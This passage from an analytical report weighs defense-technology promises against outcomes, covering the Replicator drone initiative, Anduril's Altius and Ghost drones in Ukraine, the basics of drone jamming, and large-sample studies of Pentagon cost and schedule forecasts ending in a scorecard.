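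In DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, a Pentagon official said the administration was ensuring the "successful transition" of proven capabilities to the armed services, but declined to give figures. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the Pentagon had intended to field thousands of systems by summer 2025, but that a former official said it had fielded only hundreds. The Service's report cites the Brookings event, so its figure is not independent of Allen's. DefenseScoop reports that several current and former officials also suggested a total in the hundreds. Allen's count stopped about two months early, so the total at the deadline may have been somewhat higher.

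The exact target and the number delivered are both classified. Executives at some of the companies with contracts told The Washington Times (2025) that they did not know the target. Members of Congress have also complained that information is hard to get. Some of this secrecy is justified, since China could prepare better if it knew what was coming. But it also allows officials to declare a success that outsiders cannot check.

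Replicator's defenders say its larger purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys technology. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history published in May 2026, Hicks and Sherman write that it was "never just about buying drones". Hicks had made a similar claim before the target was missed, when, according to the Department of War, she described the initiative as being "about driving culture change just as much as technology change". The Trump administration has since pursued many of the same aims on a larger scale. However, the war in Ukraine would probably have pushed any administration in that direction, and Hicks and Sherman are judging their own work. The claim about culture is also too vague to score, unlike the claim about numbers.

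The Congressional Research Service's January 2026 update still puts the figure in the hundreds. More recent official counts cover successor programs. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to Central Command that year, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). About 94 percent of these were counter-drone systems. The rest were more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines.

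The military has received many more drones through the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small attack drones. Contractors had delivered 13,440 by August 25, 2026, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). American forces therefore got thousands of cheap drones, but a year late and through another program. A pilot typically steers these "first-person view" drones by watching video from the drone's camera, so they are a poor substitute for the autonomous systems Hicks had promised.

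### Production

Replicator depended on factories that were not ready. Aditi Kumar, a former deputy head of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that led the initiative, recalled at Brookings that AeroVironment had been producing Switchblades "in the single digits". Her office also backed unproven designs from new companies, knowing that some might not be produced in large numbers in time.

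Insiders gave The Washington Times competing explanations for the shortfall. Some blamed purchasing rules that made it almost impossible to get from a contract to a fielded system within two years. Others blamed the innovation unit for choosing companies that had only prototypes, and one former official blamed the Trump administration for treating Replicator as a low priority. That can explain only part of the delay, because nearly 17 of the 24 months had passed when Trump took office. Kumar's account supports the explanation about purchasing rules. She said every organization in the Pentagon "did exactly what it always does", only faster and with more collaboration, which was close to what Greenwalt had warned against.

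The Drone Dominance Program had both money and political support, but its deliveries were late. Its first 11 suppliers were to deliver half of 22,320 drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. After more than five months, they had delivered 60 percent, and only three had finished. Roblin attributes the delay mainly to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with American law, which bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components that Ukraine and Russia buy. The program's officials had expected the shortage and hoped that large orders would persuade companies to make more parts. Factory capacity therefore remained a serious constraint even after the Pentagon had made drones a priority.

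### Reliability

The Drone Dominance Program holds "Gauntlets", competitions in which military operators fly vendors' drones. In the first, in early 2026, only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 km. In the second, all 11 models that operators tested at long distance reached 15 km, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). These figures don't establish how much the drones improved, because the first counts drones and the second counts models. A model that reached 15 km once and crashed on every other flight might still be included in the second figure.

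Buyers can make up for some unreliability by buying more drones. If 70 percent of a model's drones reach their targets, a commander who needs 100 to arrive can send 143. This is much of the appeal of attritable systems, but it works only if the drones fail independently.

### Software that coordinates many vehicles

In May 2025 the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats off California that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), in a passage reprinted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels. Crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that stopped at more than a dozen. Anduril's command software for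 the Army also had security flaws that year.

Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and checked the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril said a software fault had forced crews to tow "several" boats, and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed.

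Stopping is sensible for a boat that cannot follow its instructions, and much safer than continuing at speed. In a battle, however, the stationary boats would have been easy targets. Having more of them would not have helped, because a fault in software that they share can stop them all at once. If each of 12 boats instead had an independent 10 percent chance of stopping, the chance of all 12 stopping would be one in a trillion.

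Clark had identified this kind of problem in 2023. Replicator's managers also took it seriously and chose seven companies to work on autonomy and command software. Kumar said that thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to direct them all. The Navy's organization made the work harder. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) summarizes a classified March 2025 report, which found that the Navy still managed such systems separately for air, surface and undersea use. The Navy also had not made the shift toward iterative development that its leaders called for in 2021.

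### How jamming works

Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals are very weak by the time they reach a drone. The satellites are about 20,000 km away, and a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a jammer 20 km from the drone sends as much power toward it as a satellite does, the jammer's signal will be a million times stronger on arrival. Receivers can pick out a signal much weaker than the surrounding noise, but there is a limit to how weak it can be. A drone that loses the signal can estimate its position from its motion sensors, but their errors accumulate, so it may drift too far off course to find its target. An enemy can also send fake satellite signals that make the drone miscalculate its position.

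The radio link to the operator is vulnerable for a similar reason. Suppose the operator is 20 km from the drone, and a jammer of equal power near the target is 2 km from it. The jammer's signal will be 100 times as strong at the drone as the operator's commands. The link is therefore most likely to fail near the end of the flight, when the operator has to aim. Hills can also block the operator's signal, especially when the drone flies low.

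Drone makers can respond by changing frequencies, adding cameras that recognize the terrain or the target, or connecting the drone to its operator with a long fiber-optic cable. The enemy then looks for a way to defeat the new version. A claim about a drone can be true one month and false the next, even though the drone has not changed.

How much of the time a drone works depends heavily on how quickly its maker responds to jamming. Suppose the enemy learns to jam a drone 12 weeks after each update. If the maker then needs two weeks to produce the next update, the drone works for 12 of every 14 weeks, or 86 percent of the time. If the maker needs 26 weeks, it works for 12 of every 38, or 32 percent. Two honest reports on the slower maker's drone, written a month apart, could disagree about whether it works.

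### Altius and Ghost in Ukraine

Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said in March 2025 that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets". But razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems* reports that the drones often lost communications and failed to hit their targets, and that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using them in 2024.

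Luckey's claim is hard to check because he did not list the targets. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that the company initially sent about 100 Altius drones in 2023. Anduril says that Russian jamming early in the war left many drones with hit rates of 10 to 15 percent. If 15 of those 100 drones hit their targets, the targets would have to be worth an average of more than $13 million each to total $200 million. Some air defense systems and ships cost that much, so the claim is possible, but it would require either very valuable targets or many more drones.

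Luckey's claim and the SBU's decision are also compatible. Luckey gave a cumulative total, which cannot fall, so the claim would still be true after Russia had learned to stop the drones. A buyer needs to know how often the current version hits its target now.

Besides the SBU, the Ukrainian Navy also used Altius drones. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract for more of them to use in the Black Sea. The British Defense Ministry told Reuters that the Navy had received them and was satisfied. The statement is some evidence that Altius is useful, perhaps because the Navy's drones were newer or because jamming is different over the sea. But it came from the government that arranged the purchase, and Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment.

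Anduril also sent about 40 Ghost drones early in the war. Four people told Reuters that the drones struggled against Russian jamming and frustrated Ukrainian soldiers. One with direct knowledge said that the company had misjudged how terrain and jamming would affect the drones' flight plans. A spokesperson replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming. That is fair as a description of the industry, but the threat was foreseeable because Russian forces had been jamming drones over eastern Ukraine since 2014.

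Anduril redesigned the Ghost and delivered the new version, the Ghost X, to the front in December 2023. The company says the Ghost X solved the earlier problems and later met new standards in American electronic warfare tests. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. A spokesperson for the Army division involved said the Ghost X had performed strongly in several climates but needed better power management in extreme cold.

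### Are test failures a good sign?

In November 2025 an Air Force plane released an Altius over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled to earth in a separate test soon afterward. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the blog post Anduril published in reply to reports of these and other failures. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote. It said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year, and compared its setbacks to the explosion of a SpaceX Starship rocket on launch.

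There is a strong case for this way of working. A crash on a test range destroys one cheap drone and may reveal a fault that would otherwise appear in combat. A company that never fails in testing is probably not testing hard enough. Raytheon's GPS control software took the opposite approach, and most of its defects turned up late, when they were expensive to fix. A columnist at Semafor wrote that if failures in testing are the biggest complaint about Anduril, the company is doing very well.

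The argument is strongest for prototypes, but Altius was already on the market. Anduril had described it as battle-ready, sent it to Ukraine and begun delivering it to Taiwan, which told Reuters it had received 131 of the company's drones in 2025. If a drone already on sale crashes in a test, customers may own drones with the same fault. The complaints from Ukraine concerned combat, where a failure may prevent a unit from completing its mission.

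Two crashes also do not establish a failure rate, since they would be 1 percent of 200 flights but 20 percent of ten. Reuters could not determine how many flights had failed. Anduril said that Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results. Anduril also said that an Army brigade with the Ghost X had performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in an exercise than units without it, but this figure means little without a definition of effectiveness.

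No test result can count against a company if successes are taken as proof that its product works and failures as proof that it is learning. Failure rates that fell from one version to the next would be better evidence of learning, especially if someone other than the vendor measured them. The Gauntlets come closer to providing such evidence than Anduril's blog post does, but the Pentagon would need to publish success rates per flight.

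### Other makers

The public evidence on other Western companies is thinner. The Washington Times reports that Ukraine has used the Switchblade 600 extensively, which suggests its forces find it useful, but the newspaper gives no hit rate. Among newer American companies, Neros has one of the best production records. It was the only one of the first 11 Drone Dominance suppliers to finish by early July 2026, with 2,400 drones, and it won an order for 2,000 more. Its drones also placed first in close-quarters battle and third in long-range strike in the second Gauntlet. These results are good evidence that Neros can build drones that work on an American range, but they do not show how well the drones resist Russian jamming.

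DroneXL reports that Germany planned drone contracts of about €300 million each for the start-ups Helsing and Stark and the established contractor Rheinmetall, although one company's drones had failed badly in recent military trials. Helsing's contract is weak evidence that its drones perform well, because Germany planned to give all three companies the same amount despite those results.

### Ukrainian makers

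Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister of Ukraine, said in November 2024 that 96 percent of the one million drones sent to the front that year were Ukrainian-made. He had an interest in promoting his country's industry, and the percentage is high partly because cheap, simple drones count as much as expensive ones. But by his figures, at most 40,000 of the drones were foreign, so American products had a small part in the war.

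Ukrainian makers had the advantage of being close to their users. Allen, who had worked on Ukrainian issues before joining Replicator, said the Ukrainians sent out software updates in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically took months or years. When a drone loses its link, the soldier using it can report the problem, and the maker can send out new software before the report is out of date. An American company selling through a long procurement process may not receive the same report until after the jammers have changed again.

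American companies can adopt this approach too. Anduril says it keeps engineers beside Ukrainian units to collect data and test updates. Two companies with Ukrainian partners, Skycutter and Ukrainian Defense Drones, won orders after the first Gauntlet. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to link frontline units with engineers and entrepreneurs, but the Pentagon does not plan to establish it until October 2027.

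### The score

| Promise | Function | Quantity | Date | Who forecast trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator: multiple thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 | Partly met | Missed | Unresolved | Greenwalt on procurement, Clark on coordination, Scharre on quantity and speed |
| Altius as a battle-ready drone | Partly met | Not scored | Not scored | |

Replicator is marked as a miss on quantity because even 999 systems would be less than half of 2,000, the smallest number that could reasonably count as "multiple thousands". Its mark for delivery date depends on when the thousands of systems on contract arrived, which the Pentagon has not said. It has no mark for cost because Hicks did not promise a price per system.

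Replicator's function is rated "partly met" based on Allen's account of one Army brigade. Its commander had no modern drones when he took over, and after recent exercises he considered Replicator's drones among his most lethal weapons. His staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen thought the Army would probably need ten times as many drones as Replicator had delivered. The rating for Altius is based on the Ukrainian Navy's reported satisfaction, and a reader who gives more weight to the SBU's decision would choose "missed".

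## Who estimated best across large samples

Case studies often cover programs that went badly, so seven cases cannot show who usually forecasts well. Several researchers have compared dozens or hundreds of forecasts with actual results. Most were cost forecasts, because the Pentagon has kept cost records in a common format for decades. In these samples, vendors and program offices were usually too optimistic, and vendors were slightly worse. Independent estimators did somewhat better, though they also sometimes estimated too low. Once work was under way, a simple arithmetic formula was about as accurate as the people running the contract.

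### The A-12 and the cost formula

In the late 1980s McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics were developing the A-12, a stealth bomber for the Navy's aircraft carriers. The program was so secret that the Pentagon's contract analysts could not see its data until March 26, 1990, during a review of major aircraft programs. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026), who was the senior analyst in their office, describes what followed.

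Gary Christle, who ran the office, concluded almost at once that costs would exceed the contract's ceiling by at least $1 billion. The companies would have to pay anything above the ceiling, and they and the Navy had said that costs would stay below it. In April John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, telephoned the two chief executives. General Dynamics conceded that costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, but McDonnell Douglas did not concede any excess. Betti thought Christle very knowledgeable but "a new kid on the block" on the A-12, and he did not press the warning on Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. On April 26 Cheney announced that the program would continue. About a month later the companies acknowledged that it would slip by a year, miss some of its specifications and exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb. Cheney canceled the program in January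 1991.

A Navy inquiry found that the companies' cost systems were excellent and that analysts had read the trend correctly, but that managers had not relied on their reports. One admiral had suppressed the bad figures so they would not distract a senior official from approving the next step. Christle served on the inquiry team, so its favorable finding about the analysts was not independent. The companies' admission is better evidence that he was right.

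The formula behind such warnings uses the budget for the work finished so far, called earned value, and the cost of that work, both of which contractors report regularly. Suppose a contract has a budget of $1,000 million, and the contractor has spent $500 million on work budgeted at $400 million. Each dollar has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work. If the rest goes equally badly, the remaining $600 million of work will cost $750 million, for a total of $1,250 million and an overrun of $250 million. Dividing the overrun so far, $100 million, by the share of work complete, 40 percent, gives the same answer.

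This shortcut works for the A-12. Christensen's *Cost overrun optimism* (1994) reports that the program was $459 million over budget when it was 37 percent complete. Dividing $459 million by 0.37 gives a final overrun of about $1.24 billion. The contractors forecast a final overrun of $354 million. To be right, they would have had to finish the other 63 percent of the work for $105 million less than its budget. The Navy program manager's forecast was slightly higher than the contractors' but still below the existing overrun. The true final overrun is unknown because Cheney canceled the aircraft. The $1.24 billion is not directly comparable with Christle's $1 billion, since he measured from the ceiling, which was higher than the budget.

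The inquiry treated the formula's answer as a minimum because overruns had rarely shrunk in the past. *An analysis of cost overruns on defense acquisition contracts* (Christensen, 1993) cites a Pentagon review of 500 contracts, which found that a contract at least 15 percent complete was unlikely to recover from an overrun.

### Contractors and program offices

The head of the A-12 inquiry suspected that other programs had the same problem. Christensen, an Air Force major who taught accounting, tested this on 64 completed contracts from 1971 to 1991. At each stage from 10 percent complete onward, he compared the overrun to date with the final overrun that the contractor and the program office forecast. He called a forecast unrealistic if it was lower than the overrun to date.

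By that standard, the average forecast from both sources was unrealistic throughout the life of the contracts, and the contractors' was worse. The final overrun averaged 18 percent and ranged from 3 percent under budget to 109 percent over. Christensen found much the same pattern in development and production, in all three services, and in both fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts. Fixed-price contractors often had to bear part of the overrun, which suggests they were not simply hiding costs they expected the government to pay. However, he chose the contracts by judgment rather than at random, and a minority of managers could have forecast well without it showing in the averages.

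After the A-12, the Pentagon required program managers to justify any forecast of final cost ("estimate at completion," or EAC) that was lower than the formula's. Forecasts then became more realistic. Christensen's *Is the Cumulative SCI-Based EAC an Upper Bound to the Final Cost* compared the formula with the forecasts of contractors and program offices on 120 contracts from 1992 to 2003. The table gives the average error at three stages, with a minus sign where the forecast was too low. The figure in parentheses is the typical size of an error in either direction (the root-mean-square error), calculated from the study's averages and spreads.

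| Work complete | Formula | Contractor | Program office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −21.1% (32%) | −16.4% (32%) | −16.3% (34%) |
| 50% | −10.5% (21%) | −5.8% (22%) | −2.8% (24%) |
| 70% | −3.2% (14%) | +0.8% (15%) | +2.6% (18%) |

Contractors and program offices were less biased than the formula, but their errors were more scattered. For any single contract, the formula was therefore about as accurate, and slightly more accurate in the later stages. The comparison is a little unfair to program offices, because their data include at least one estimate of zero at each stage, which is probably a missing entry. Some of the early shortfall may also reflect work that the government added after the forecast.

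Some experts had proposed a harsher version of the formula as a worst case. It divides the remaining work by cost efficiency times schedule efficiency, which is the finished work as a share of the work planned by that date. In the example above, suppose the plan called for $500 million of work by now and the contractor has finished $400 million. Its schedule efficiency is 0.8, so the combined efficiency is 0.64 and the remaining $600 million of work will cost $937.5 million. The forecast overrun rises from $250 million to about $438 million. Yet at 20 percent complete, this worst-case forecast was still 18 percent below the average final cost.

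The ordinary formula is a reliable floor only in the first half of a contract. In *Is the CPI-Based EAC a Lower Bound to the Final Cost*, Christensen and Rees studied 52 contracts that started after 1991 and found the formula 10.7 percent too low at 20 percent complete but almost exact at 70 percent. They left out contracts whose managers had reset the budget to cover an overrun, which were 16 percent of the completed contracts in the database. Buyers probably need a warning most on those contracts. The formula is most useful as a check on a more optimistic contractor. When the contractor's forecast was lower than the formula's, the formula was more accurate 79 percent of the time in a 1982 study of 21 Navy contracts that Christensen cites.

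The evidence that costs themselves improved after the A-12's cancellation is less clear. Christensen and Templin (2002) studied 240 contracts in *EAC Evaluation Methods*. Among the 147 that ended before 1992, the average overrun grew from 1.7 percent when they were 20 percent complete to 6.5 percent at the end. Among the 52 that began after 1991, it grew only from 2.6 to 4.4 percent, which could be chance. They speculate that the cancellation frightened managers into better habits. But the second group includes only contracts that began and nearly finished within about ten years, which favors short, untroubled ones. The 41 contracts under way at the end of 1991 overran by an average of 13.9 percent.

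### Why first estimates start low

The formula doesn't help before work begins, when the government makes its largest commitment. McNicol (2022), in *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs (Revised)*, examined the first official estimates for 156 completed programs, comparing those approved when defense money was scarce with those approved when it was plentiful.

| Period of approval | Average unit cost growth, money scarce | Average unit cost growth, money plentiful |
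|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1965–1986 | 46% | 18% |
| Fiscal 1987–2009 | 37% | 2% |

McNicol's explanation is that program managers understate costs when they have to compete harder for funds. A manager can assume a lighter aircraft, since estimators use weight to predict cost. Managers can also assume that the service will buy more units each year than its budget is likely to allow, or that a new method such as computer-aided design will save a lot of money. Senior officials may know that the estimate is doubtful and approve it anyway, because the alternatives are to delay, cancel or shrink a program the service needs.

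The theory also predicts that high-priority programs, which face less competition, will overrun less, and they did. But the evidence is only moderately strong, because McNicol's statistical model accounts for about a quarter of the variation in cost growth, and the effects of funding and priority both narrowly miss the usual 5 percent significance level. If he is right, the same program office will be better calibrated when funding is plentiful than when it is tight, even though it knows no more about the technology. Buyers should therefore consider how badly a forecaster needs the money as well as how much the forecaster knows.

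### What a disagreement is worth

Independent estimators do not compete for funding. McNicol and colleagues set out to score the procurement estimates for 63 programs approved between 1985 and 1998, but found the records they needed for only 25. They called an estimate acceptable if it was within 25 percent of the actual cost. The independent estimates were acceptable in 18 cases and the services' own in 15, so the independent estimators were only slightly more accurate, and they were more useful as a source of warnings.

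| Independent estimate | Service estimate too low | Service estimate acceptable | Service estimate too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 percent of the service's (17 programs) | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| More than 10 percent above the service's (8 programs) | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The services' estimates were too low in 8 of the 25 programs, or 32 percent. The share was 75 percent among programs where the independent estimators objected and 12 percent among the rest.

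By the same figures, the independent estimators objected to 75 percent of the service's estimates that proved too low and 12 percent of the others, so an objection was 6.4 times as likely when the estimate was too low. A buyer who thinks there is an even chance that an estimate is too low should raise that probability to about 86 percent after an objection. A buyer who starts at 10 percent should raise it to about 41 percent.

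Those numbers are probably too generous, because 8 of the 18 "acceptable" ratings depend on judgment. Six of the 17 programs without a dispute grew by more than 25 percent, but the researchers excused four because they attributed the growth to something other than a bad estimate. They could not calculate the growth in four of the eight disputes. In those four, they scored the service's estimate as too low because later events had supported the independent estimators' main objection.

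If we drop the excuses and leave out the four disputes that lack figures, the service's estimate was too low in two of four disputed cases and six of 17 undisputed ones. An objection is only 1.6 times as likely when the service's estimate is too low as when it is not, so the buyer who started at 50 percent should raise that to about 62 percent. With so few cases, even that difference could be due to chance. The judgments were defensible, since an estimator cannot foresee every mismanaged contract, but a buyer has to pay for the mismanagement too. It seems safest to treat a disagreement as a real warning whose strength is uncertain.

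Independent estimators can also be far too optimistic. In two of the eight disputes, their estimate was well above the service's but still more than 25 percent too low. The Pentagon funded only one program entirely at the independent estimate. That estimate was nearly double the service's, and the program still cost 20 to 25 percent more than the estimate. Officials sometimes resist high estimates, arguing that contractors will spend whatever they are given. McNicol and colleagues looked for signs of this in that program and found none.

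### CAPE's record since 2009

CAPE, the Pentagon's cost office, says that cost growth and the gap between its estimates and the military services' have both shrunk. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) reports that the median gap fell over time from 6.9 percent to 2.1 percent. It also reports that median cost growth was 27 percent for programs approved in the ten years before the 2009 law that created CAPE, and 3 percent for those approved in the ten years after it.

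This would be a remarkable improvement if it lasts, but the newer programs have had less time to go wrong. A program approved in 2018 had been running for only about four years when the Pentagon wrote the report. The Pentagon also used the report to argue that CAPE needed more staff. Its figures compare CAPE's estimates with the services' estimates, not with final costs, so the gap may have shrunk because the services became more realistic or because CAPE moved toward them. If the typical gap is now about 2 percent, a 10 percent gap should be rare, and a buyer has more reason to notice it.

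### Average overruns and delays

A forecaster who knows nothing about a program can still start from the record of earlier ones. McNicol and colleagues report cost growth for 138 major programs approved between 1970 and 1997, adjusted for inflation and changes in quantity. Ninety-one ended within 25 percent of their procurement estimates. Forty exceeded their estimates by at least 25 percent, with average growth of 70 percent, and accounted for more than three-quarters of all the growth. The other seven cost at least 25 percent less than estimated. In all, 42 programs cost less than estimated.

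A critic who predicted an overrun of 25 percent or more for every program would have been wrong 71 percent of the time. Most programs came reasonably close to their estimates, and a minority accounted for most of the total overrun. The average overrun is therefore a poor forecast for any one program, but a good guide to how much a buyer of many programs should hold in reserve.

Delays are more uniform. Jones, White and colleagues (2023), in *Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades*, measured how long 120 programs took to go from the start of full development to a first usable capability, and compared total costs for about 180. They divided each delay by the time the program actually took, which gives a smaller percentage than dividing by the planned time. For example, a program planned for eight years that takes ten has slipped by 20 percent of its actual time but 25 percent of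 its planned time. The table shows their medians converted to shares of planned time.

| Decade of approval | Median delay, as share of planned time | Median change in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 32% | +44% |
| 1980s | 25% | −2% |
| 1990s | 27% | +26% |
| 2000s | 27% | +12% |
| 2010s | 9% | +2% |

For forty years the typical program took a quarter to a third longer than planned. The apparent improvement in the 2010s is not statistically significant, and programs that are still running may slip further. The cost figures include changes in quantity, so the small fall for the 1980s may partly reflect the Pentagon's cuts to orders after the Cold War. The real record is also worse than the table shows, because Jones and colleagues excluded 26 terminated programs, an approach that leaves out failures like Future Combat Systems.

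Their clearest finding is that the standard deviation of total cost growth fell in every decade, from 3.62 times the original estimate in the 1970s to 0.37 times in the 2010s. Very large misses have become less common, although part of the fall is again because the latest programs are still young.

GAO found in 2026 that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*. The true average may be longer, because some programs had not updated their delivery dates to reflect known delays. One example is the Orca, a large uncrewed submarine that the Navy began in 2017. The first prototype arrived in September 2025, and over the past year the expected delivery of the other four slipped by more than a year.

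### Performance and the forecasts for 2020

Buyers want a system that works, and cost and schedule are only proxies for that. The Army's DCGS-A intelligence software, for example, failed far more often than its requirement allowed, which no cost report would have revealed. The cost studies above therefore can't be used to determine who best predicts performance. That would require comparing the promised effectiveness and reliability of many systems with what operational testers measured.

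Vendors may be the more optimistic party here too. The Army's program office for a new short-range air defense missile found some critical technologies less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Program officials told GAO they could not say definitively why, but that the companies may have interpreted maturity "in less restrictive terms". This is only one program, and GAO did not say which assessment was right.

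The best large sample bearing on performance comes from people who forecast whole technologies. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020, all published around the 1990s. They came from a think-tank report, a magazine article, a book by the defense analyst Michael O'Hanlon, an Army study project and a thriller by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scoring each one, and the average score was 0.76.

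The test was lenient. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had built and qualified such a system by 2020, was selling it, or was using it even experimentally. Even the Army's failed augmented-reality headsets might satisfy such a test for the forecast that a sensor on a soldier's gun would project targets onto a heads-up display. The scientists also gave partial credit, and the study left out important technologies that nobody had forecast. Kott and Perconti made the test stricter in one respect by removing the forecasters' caveats, which turned "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction. Perconti directed the Army Research Laboratory and Kott was its chief scientist, and the laboratory had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

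A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti describe, found a much lower success rate. Only 14 percent of technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were successful, compared with 38 to 39 percent of shorter ones. The study's test was much harder than Kott and Perconti's, because the event had to happen close to the predicted year. The allowed error was 30 percent of the forecast period, so an event predicted for 25 years ahead had to happen between 17.5 and 32.5 years after the forecast. If it happened after 15 years, Fye and colleagues would count the forecast as a miss, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a success.

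The two results are compatible because experts were fairly good at predicting what someone would be able to build within a generation, but poor at predicting when. A military buyer needs a product that works for its own troops by a certain date, so the 14 percent figure is probably more relevant to it, though Fye's sample covered technology in general.

Kott and Perconti also found a large difference between kinds of technology, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Forecasts about sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87. Forecasts about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, and the worst category, weapons fired at targets in direct view, averaged 0.50. An earlier study of predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar difference. About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with less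 than 50 percent in other fields. The study suggested that forecasters in 1967 could already see computers steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, and extend the trend.

Information technology was the easier kind to forecast, even though Future Combat Systems, DCGS-A and the GPS control software all had trouble with it. The forecasts were about whether a technology would exist, while those programs had to make many technologies work together on a fixed schedule. A forecaster could be right that networks of sensors would find targets by 2020 and still be wrong about any particular program to build such a network.

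### When the skeptics were wrong

Not all the forecasters for 2020 were optimistic. O'Hanlon expected neither electromagnetic guns nor laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. Peters, however, described an aircraft armed with an electromagnetic gun, and two of the other sources predicted an airborne laser that could destroy enemy aircraft. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters with one another, partly because O'Hanlon had discussed his uncertainties at length and a novelist's first aim is to entertain. Their study therefore cannot show whether enthusiasts or skeptics did better.

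Skeptics have made some large mistakes. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, critics of the M1 Abrams tank argued that it was too complicated for war and that its turbine engine would break down too often and burn too much fuel. They were right about the fuel, and early versions did have reliability problems. But in the 1991 ground war against Iraq, most of the tanks kept running, and Iraqi fire destroyed few if any of them. The critics had judged the tank partly on faults that the Army later reduced. This mistake is easy to make with any system still in development, especially software.

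Forecasts of American casualties in that war were further off. Several analysts expected thousands of deaths, and some expected many more, but about 150 Americans died in combat. Many of the forecasters assumed that Iraq's army, which had just fought Iran for eight years, would resist much harder than it did. They used past wars as a reference class, which is normally good practice, but they chose wars that were a poor match for a long air campaign followed by a short ground attack in open desert.

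Professional estimators sometimes overestimate costs. In two of the eight disputes that McNicol and colleagues studied, the service's lower figure was closer to the actual cost than the independent estimate was. A buyer who had followed the independent estimate would have set aside money that another program could have used, or perhaps canceled a worthwhile program. Overestimates seldom lead to an inquiry like the one into the A-12, so estimators have less opportunity to learn from them.

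## What the cases share and where they differ

Large samples show who usually forecasts well, but they contain little evidence about whether the systems worked. The seven cases contain more. Some cases involved more than one promise, so the table has ten rows. A dash means that nobody made a claim specific enough to score, or that no correct forecast is known.

| Case and main claim | Who made it | Function | Quantity | Date | Cost | Who forecast the outcome |
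|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing: machines with sight, speech and judgment in about ten years | DARPA | Partly met | — | Missed | — | Brooks and Everett; Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility on reliability |
| Patriot: stops nearly every Scud | Army, Raytheon, President Bush | Missed | Met | — | — | Israeli operators, on the clock error only |
| Future Combat Systems (FCS): 15 networked brigades, the first equipment by 2010 | Army, with Boeing and SAIC | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Fernandez on risk; GAO on technology and schedule; the Cost Analysis Improvement Group on cost |
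| DCGS-A: one intelligence network that fuses reports | Army | Partly met | — | — | — | DOT&E, in part |
| NGC2: a prototype for one division in 11 months | Anduril's team and the Army | Partly met | — | Met | — | Anduril's team and the Army, on the date |
| OCX: new GPS control software in about six years | Raytheon and the Air Force | Missed | — | Missed | Missed | Pentagon review teams, Air Force cost analysts, the Defense Contract Management Agency and GAO, on schedule |
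| Project Maven: models that find objects in drone video by the end of 2017 | The Pentagon | Partly met | — | Met | — | The project's leaders, on the date |
| Maven Smart System (MSS): one platform for faster targeting | The project's leaders | Met | — | — | — | Cukor |
| Replicator: multiple thousands of autonomous systems in two years | Deputy Secretary Hicks | Partly met | Missed | Unresolved | — | Greenwalt, Clark and Scharre |
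| Altius: a battle-ready drone | Anduril | Partly met | — | — | — | — |

The programs fully delivered the promised function for only one of the ten claims and failed to deliver it for three. For the other six, they produced something useful that fell short of the claim.

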